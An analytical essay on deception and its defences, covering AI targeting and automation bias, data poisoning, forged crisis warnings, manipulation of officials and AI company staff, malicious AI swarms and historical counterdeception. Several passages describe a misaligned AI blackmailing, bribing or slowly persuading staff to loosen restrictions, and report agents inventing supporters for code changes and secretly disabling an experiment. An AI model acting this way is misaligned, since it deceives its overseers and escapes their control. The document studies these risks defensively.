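Armed forces now use AI to process reports and suggest targets. American forces used one such system, Maven, extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that Maven had earlier let a 20-person unit match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that this gives opponents a reason to corrupt the data. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* predicts that the United States will face the same methods it might use against others. Part of what Major General Ionov called an enemy's "decision-making algorithm" is now software, and far fewer people are there to notice a mistake. The software also helps determine what a commander sees before making any judgement, as DKI APCSS's *Algorithmic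 Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026) points out.

Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future officers defer to AI. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person answered, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier questions, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

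Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates how much people distrust AI because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research that found much more deference, with people in high-stakes operations accepting automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. The West Point experiment gives reason to doubt that officers generally defer this much, but probably understates the problem in a real headquarters. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft and answered for themselves before they saw the advice. An officer with hundreds of suggested targets may see the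 machine's answer first and have no time to check it.

Greater suspicion would carry its own risks. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

### A false picture in a military crisis

The most dangerous use of these methods would be to convince a nuclear-armed government that an attack was coming. A deceiver might forge a general's order or corrupt a warning system's data. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that faulty advice from decision support systems could cause unintended escalation even if a human remains formally in control.

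The step most likely to fail in this route is keeping the false picture credible until leaders act. A government can check the picture against satellite images, radar, spies' reports and direct messages from the other side, and a deceiver is unlikely to control all of those. According to a Brookings paper on faked video and audio in war, armed forces are likely to try forged orders even though such tactics will often fail.

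A deadline helps a deceiver because it leaves the target less time to compare sources. If leaders had several hours to do so, most forgeries would probably fail. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This is weak evidence about governments, since no humans played and the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

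### Influence over a few officials or AI company staff

AI agents could more quietly influence the few people whose decisions matter most. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers an AI that works inside the company that made it and has goals its developers did not intend. It might blackmail or bribe an employee to give it more access. It might also convince sincere employees that it deserves more freedom, or earn their trust through months of useful safety research and then present each restriction as an obstacle to that research.

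Dassanayake and colleagues thought 2025 models probably couldn't sustain such a campaign. Agents have since invented supporters for a code change and secretly disabled an experiment, but there is no public case of an agent gradually winning over a colleague.

An AI assistant may have years of its target's questions, drafts and complaints, far more information than the chatbots in the persuasion experiments received. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) discusses using AI models to simulate individual users and predict their responses. An attacker could test an approach on such a simulation, although the real person might respond quite differently.

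The plan is most likely to fail when the person who has been persuaded needs others to accept the resulting action. Important decisions usually need several people's agreement, and an AI company can record and search what its own system writes to staff. Garbo never worked under those conditions. But requiring several people's agreement is a much weaker protection if they all consult the same AI, because their agreement would look independent without being so. An official who uses an assistant privately is also more exposed than an employee of an AI company, because the official's colleagues can't see the conversations.

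### Malicious swarms and mass confusion

The best-known forecast of mass manipulation is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms at once.

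A swarm of AI agents could make an opinion look popular by having apparently unconnected people express it in many different communities. It could test millions of small variations in wording, harass critics until they withdrew from public life, and publish so much invented discussion that later AI models learned from it. At the extreme, it could spread doubt about courts and election officials until voters accepted a postponed election. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms, governments and the public respond.

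A few operators have already used AI to decide how accounts react to posts or to hold live political conversations, but investigators have found little evidence that AI-run accounts reach a large audience.

The best argument against the forecast is that AI agents may not find an audience, which is the weakest step in this route. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content. They treat the operation as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But more labour wouldn't necessarily have brought more readers. The number of views the AI-written Rybar tweets received seems to have depended mostly on how many followers each account already had. A swarm might build its own following over months, but nobody has yet documented one doing this at scale.

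Growing distrust could also limit what swarms achieve, because a crowd of strangers online will be less convincing if people assume they are machines. The same people may also dismiss real protesters and accurate warnings, much as armies have rejected genuine plans captured from the enemy. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, says that doubt about what is true makes it harder for the United States to unite against an attack. Schroeder and colleagues add that some attackers may welcome exposure because it spreads doubt. That is possible, but the theory is very hard to test if both secrecy and exposure count as success.

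Defenders can use agents too. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that friendly swarms would cancel out hostile ones, because outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and honest campaigners can't pretend to be other people. They are probably right about propaganda, but defenders don't have to rely on it. They can also use AI to look for accounts that act together, and platforms have login and device records that attackers can't see. Platforms may not make the effort, though, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue.

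Attention is much less scarce in an emergency. On election night or after an explosion, millions of people search for news before reliable reports exist, and a false story can reach them even if the account posting it has few followers. A swarm of AI agents would be most likely to succeed in those few hours, particularly if officials also had to decide before the facts were clear.

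## What defences are on record, and how well do they work?

Intelligence services have looked for defences against deception for decades. Heuer assessed five in 1981. He doubted that collecting more information, being more alert to deception, or giving more weight to signs of an imminent attack would help much on its own. He offered the other two only as suggestions: comparing rival explanations systematically and creating a staff to look for deception.

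### More information and more suspicion

American intelligence had relied mainly on better collection. Heuer agreed that new technical systems answered narrow questions more accurately, but thought they had added little to estimates of other governments' intentions. Analysts can count the tanks near a border from satellite images without learning whether anyone means to use them. Extra reports also tend to make analysts more confident in what they already believe, so he wanted counterdeception to focus first on analysis. The exception is information that fits only one explanation, such as the departure of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria in October 1973.

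Heuer compared alert analysts to a magician's audience, which expects a trick and still looks where the magician wants. Alertness can help people who have never considered deception notice something they had overlooked, but otherwise it mostly leaves them relying on what they already believed. Warnings about a specific bias don't help much either. In one experiment on anchoring, people still adjusted their estimates too little from a starting figure after researchers had shown them the error and urged them to correct it.

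Israel had good reason to be alert in November 1977, four years after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria, and its military intelligence thought President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a ruse. The chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, gave a similar warning in a newspaper interview a few days before Sadat arrived. The political damage Sadat would suffer from the visit was a better guide to his intentions than the offer itself, because a speech to Israel's parliament was certain to enrage his Arab allies whatever he did afterwards.

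The estimate did little harm because Israel's government invited Sadat anyway. The government also had another source, since its foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, had secretly met an Egyptian envoy in Morocco that September, apparently without military intelligence knowing. If the government had relied on the estimate and refused the visit, the analysts could have gone on believing they had seen through a trick.

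Abraham Ben-Zvi's advice to give warning signs more weight would have helped Israel in 1973, but it would also produce more false alarms, and Heuer saw no way to know in advance when to follow it. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. If one alarming build-up in twenty leads to an attack, an army that always mobilises will do so twenty times for each attack. This is still worth doing if an attack on an unprepared army would do more than twenty times as much harm as a mobilisation.

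The EU Institute for Security Studies' *Smoke and mirrors* (2025) describes a similar dilemma over Russian violations of Polish, Romanian and Estonian airspace. Either a weak response or an overreaction may encourage bolder violations, and an overreaction would also frighten the public. The paper recommends "cognitive security", which means protecting people's perceptions and decisions from outside manipulation. That is a sensible goal, but a government still has to judge how strongly to respond.

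### Comparing rival explanations

Heuer later turned his main suggestion into an eight-step method, which British and American intelligence agencies now teach. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, his guide to it, tells a group of analysts to list every reasonable explanation, then the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. They then put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and consider how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

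Suppose a neighbouring country has moved troops to the border. It may be holding an exercise, preparing an attack, or bluffing to win a concession. A plus means the evidence fits the explanation, and a minus means it doesn't.

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops gather at the border | + | + | + |
| The government calls it an exercise | + | + | + |
| Field hospitals receive supplies of blood | − | + | + |
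| The government makes no demands | + | + | − |
| The government announces that reservists are going home | + | − | − |

The troops and the government's description fit all three explanations, so the analysts delete those rows. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness he has. The analysts then try to rule explanations out by counting the minuses. They largely ignore the pluses, because it is easy to find evidence for almost any reasonable explanation. Exercise and attack have one minus each, and bluff has two.

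The analysts also have to ask what would change if a crucial piece of evidence were false. The only evidence against an attack is the announcement about reservists, which the neighbour could make whether or not it planned to attack. Egypt announced a release of reservists two days before it attacked in 1973. Without the announcement, nothing in the table counts against an attack, and it becomes the leading explanation. Finally, the analysts report how likely each explanation is and list future events that would change their minds.

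A count of minuses isn't a probability, however. Suppose that only 5 percent of such build-ups lead to an attack, and leave out the bluff for simplicity. If an army sends blood to its field hospitals in 90 percent of cases when it means to attack and 10 percent when it is only exercising, the chance of an attack is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32 \text{ percent}$$

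An exercise is still about twice as likely as an attack, even though the attack hypothesis has fewer minuses. The defender should probably mobilise anyway, because an attack would be so damaging.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, warned that the method can even make analysts easier to deceive if they ask only how strongly the evidence suggests an explanation. In their example, analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and conclude that it is probably working on nuclear weapons. But krypton is also useful for finding leaks in pipelines, and a government could release some on purpose to frighten its neighbours. The analysts therefore need to estimate how likely they would be to detect the gas if there were no weapons programme. Stech and Elsässer's version of the method requires this estimate, while Heuer's guide suggests something similar only as an optional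 refinement.

Heuer's guide also tells analysts to keep deception as a possible explanation until they have disproved it, or at least searched for it systematically, because a good deceiver leaves little evidence. This is reasonable, but it could also have prevented analysts from ever rejecting the Israeli theory of 1977. Analysts can reduce this danger by writing down beforehand what they would expect to see if nobody were deceiving them.

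### Does the method improve judgement?

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, received training in the method and had to use it. All the analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues such as his language and age. The most likely tribe had a probability of 46 percent. Nine of the 25 trained analysts and 8 of 24 untrained ones chose it, so the training made almost no difference to the answers.

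The training did change how the analysts worked. Twenty trained analysts considered how well each clue distinguished between the tribes, compared with 8 untrained ones, and the trained group rated the clues' usefulness more accurately. But only 3 trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 untrained ones. The border example has the same weakness, because counting minuses ignores how rare attacks are. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 percent, but on average they added up to 177 percent in the trained group and 154 percent in the untrained group. The difference between the groups could be chance.

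Simple arithmetic helped more. When researchers rescaled each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 and averaged the answers of all 50, the average error fell from 23 percentage points to 9. Much of this improvement came from smoothing out extreme answers, and averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging made the ranking of the tribes more accurate only when the answers came from analysts.

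This experiment didn't test the method against deception, because the analysts knew that the captive had taken a truth serum and that his answers were accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) used sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found no advantage. But even an unreliable source is easier to deal with than an opponent who chooses what the analysts see.

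The bias that the method is meant to correct may also be less common than Heuer thought. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they tested did not simply choose the explanation with the most supporting evidence. They also gave 161 university students and staff the same kind of problem in different layouts. A table with the explanations in rows reduced the bias, but Heuer's layout, which puts them in columns, did not. But nobody in these tests had spent months defending an earlier judgement, which is when Heuer expected the bias to be strongest.

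The method leaves a record that colleagues can check, which may be reason enough to use it. But the experiments provide little evidence that it makes analysts more accurate.

### Official dissenters

Some questions are too complicated for one analyst to argue both sides. Heuer's example was whether the Soviet Union was deceiving the United States about its missiles during arms control negotiations. He suggested a counterdeception staff could develop the case for deception, much as counterintelligence officers check human sources. But he didn't want the staff to become an institutional devil's advocate, which argues against whatever the majority thinks.

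After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review department to challenge its own assessments. The government also strengthened research units in the foreign ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, so that it would depend less on a single view. These reforms prevented neither the mistaken estimate of 1977 nor the surprise attack of 2023. They may have helped on other occasions, but this would be hard to detect if the warnings led only to quiet precautions.

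Colleagues can dismiss an official dissenter as only doing the job. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, groups thought more widely when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. But sincere dissenters also need a way to reach the people who make the decision. Before the 1973 and 2023 attacks on Israel, an Israeli analyst in each case recognised the danger, but a superior withheld or rejected the warning.

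### The captured radios in the Netherlands

Authentication means checking that a message comes from its apparent sender. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's wartime sabotage organisation, gave its radio operators security checks, which were deliberate errors known only to the operator and London. If the Germans captured an operator and made him transmit, he could leave the checks out.

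German counterintelligence captured Huub Lauwers, an SOE radio operator in the Netherlands, on 6 March 1942. In the messages he sent after his capture, he left out both of his security checks, which were meant to show that he was transmitting freely, and inserted the letters "CAU" and "GHT". London accepted the messages and kept sending agents and weapons to places where the Germans were waiting. The Germans captured 54 agents sent from England, and only four survived.

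London's first mistake was understandable, because free operators sometimes forgot their checks too, so one missing check was weak evidence of capture. Suppose the Germans control 5 percent of operators, and that controlled operators omit their checks in 90 percent of messages and free operators in 30 percent. After one message without checks, there is only about a 14 percent chance that the operator is under German control. After five in a row, the chance is 93 percent. It would be lower if some free operators habitually forgot, but London should have stopped treating each omission as a separate slip.

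Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later said he had noticed that the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, although agents under pressure in other countries made them. Stech and Elsässer describe similar advice from R. V. Jones, who suggested detecting fakes by checking how much the data vary as well as whether they look normal on average. He also recommended experiments that force an opponent to reveal more. Marks did this by sending a message so garbled that an ordinary agent could not have decoded it. The reply suggested that German codebreakers had worked on it. In another test, a British operator signed off with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", and the other side automatically answered "HH".

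Marks reported his suspicions in January 1943, but his superiors took no action for months. SOE was competing with Britain's older secret service and had reason to want its Dutch network to be real. The economist Hugh van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call its behaviour "tunnel vision", and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans controlled their radios. Authentication worked in that the warning reached London, but its recipients could ignore it.

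An independent source gives no protection if the defender lets the suspect source discredit it, and the British made this mistake too. In autumn 1943 two captured agents escaped and reached London, where they could have exposed the whole deception. But the Germans had already sent a message, supposedly from another agent, saying that the two men had joined the German side, and the British imprisoned them until after the Normandy landings.

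Every new parachute drop also gave the Germans feedback by showing that London still trusted the radios. Denying a deceiver feedback is sensible in principle, and Fortitude would have been much harder if Germany had changed its ciphers. But a target often doesn't know what it is giving away. It may also have to choose between stopping its losses and hiding its suspicions. If London had abruptly stopped the drops, the Germans would have realised that it knew about the deception.

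### Publishing Russia's plans in 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments publicised a great deal of intelligence about Russia's plans. In January the United States said that Russia had sent saboteurs to stage an attack on its own proxy forces, and Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom Moscow was considering as a leader in Kyiv. In February American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack, using actors and corpses.

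The disclosures did not prevent the invasion, but they probably made it harder for Russia to find a believable excuse. Staged incidents appeared in eastern Ukraine, but journalists and researchers were expecting them and quickly found signs of fakery. Western governments rejected Russia's justification and agreed on heavy sanctions within days. It's less clear how much the disclosures contributed to that unity, because such an open invasion might have produced it anyway.

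They also failed to convince some of the governments that most needed convincing. In late January President Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. The French armed forces chief, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French intelligence had thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia. The French, like Israel in 1973, held to a theory about what the opponent would consider worthwhile.

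The United States had damaged its credibility with false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and it withheld most of the evidence behind its published conclusions to protect its sources. When a reporter asked a State Department spokesman for proof of the planned film, the spokesman could offer only his own announcement. A successful disclosure can also look like a false alarm. If Russia had cancelled the film because of the publicity, sceptics could have said that it never existed. Publishing intelligence also shows the opponent what you know.

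### Warnings and labels

Governments and platforms can also warn people about manipulation in general, which psychologists call inoculation or "prebunking". Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed people short videos about common techniques, such as scapegoating and false choices. In a YouTube trial, viewers tested within a day or so were about five percentage points better at recognising a technique. That is useful for a cheap advert, but recognising a technique in a quiz doesn't show that people will resist it when it supports something they want to believe.

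Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on games that teach players to spot misinformation, and found that the games mostly made players rate all news as less reliable, without improving their ability to tell true from false. Israeli intelligence made this mistake about Sadat, and it would help an influencer who wants people to distrust everything. The exercise in which people role-played a model in training is more encouraging, because it reduced compliance with an actual AI persuader.

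One defence is to label messages that come from AI. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and told some of them that an AI had written it. The message changed opinions by about ten points on average, and the label made no significant difference to that change, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. People may reasonably judge an argument on its merits, whoever wrote it. A label is more useful when the source is part of the evidence, as with a crowd of supposedly independent supporters or a video of a general giving an order.

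Labelling some false items can also make unlabelled false items seem more accurate, as Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found with warnings on news headlines. This is a serious problem for AI labels because honest companies will apply them but covert operators will remove them, and people used to seeing labels may then trust the operators' unlabelled material more.

### Laws and company policies

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a system only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. A company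 that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The manipulation ban applies if distorting behaviour is either a system's aim or its effect, so a company can't defend itself just by claiming a harmless purpose. But the condition of significant harm may exclude much of what the persuasion experiments measured. It is hard to say whether moving someone's view of a tax by ten points with partly inaccurate claims counts as significant harm. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which include most of what the Chinese and American planners want to build.

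The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most powerful models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, including of "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models.

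These duties apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, and that model could fall well below the threshold, so size is a poor guide to this danger.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat manipulation differently in their frameworks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, listed persuasion among four dangers that the company would measure before releasing a model. OpenAI removed it from the 2025 version and instead deals with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold to its framework in September 2025, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It has tried to measure this ability in experiments with Gemini 3 Pro.

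Anthropic's scaling policy has focused on weapons and on AI that can automate AI research. The company's main statement on manipulation is in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. But a written principle doesn't guarantee good conduct, and six months later Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented supporters for its malicious code change.

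### Which defences work against AI agents?

Many of these defences assume an opponent who works slowly, has limited staff, or has a name and reputation to lose. Software may have none of these limits, which affects some defences much more than others.

| Defence | What it relies on | Use against AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing explanations | Time, and a manageable number of reports | Good for major decisions, too slow for thousands of messages |
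| Independent channels | Sources that the deceiver cannot reach | Good, unless the sources all rely on the same AI or websites |
| Authentication | A secret or device that an impostor lacks, and staff who act on a failed check | Good against impostors, useless against an agent misusing its own valid account |
| Denying feedback | Private reactions | Difficult online, where replies and votes are public |
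| Public exposure | An opponent that fears embarrassment, or an audience that needs a warning | Can warn the audience, but hardly deters anonymous accounts |
| Laws and company policies | A developer or user whom regulators can find | Reach large companies, but not models on private computers |

Defenders also gain a way to test what influences an AI agent's decisions. Researchers can return the agent to the moment before a decision and change one detail at a time, whereas nobody could return Rommel to the desert with a different map. UK AISI did this with Mythos 5. Jones recommended this kind of experiment, and researchers can repeat it as often as they like. The results are less reliable if the agent recognises a test, and outsiders can't run the experiment on a model that a hostile state keeps to itself.

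Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose monitoring AI systems the way intelligence services monitor hostile armies, by agreeing on warning signs in advance. They list seven signs, including manipulation and deception, and grade the danger from level 0 to level 5. The Mythos 5 incident shows how difficult the grading could be. It happened during a test, which fits level 1, but it affected a real software project, which suggests level 2. It also combined several warning signs with deliberate concealment, which are features of level 4. Companies should decide how to grade such cases beforehand, because after an incident they will have a reason to choose the lowest level.

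The easiest protection may be to slow down the few decisions that are hard to reverse. Even an AI agent that can invent a hundred supporters in a minute can't get an official to act before a compulsory waiting period ends. A delay also gives other sources time to report, though it helps little in a real emergency.

Where possible, defenders should test the claim itself, because this works even if they never find out who is behind it. The member of the public who examined Mythos 5's code in an isolated environment didn't need to know whether its supporters were real. In 1942 the Germans could have sent a patrol to see whether the sand was as soft as the map showed.
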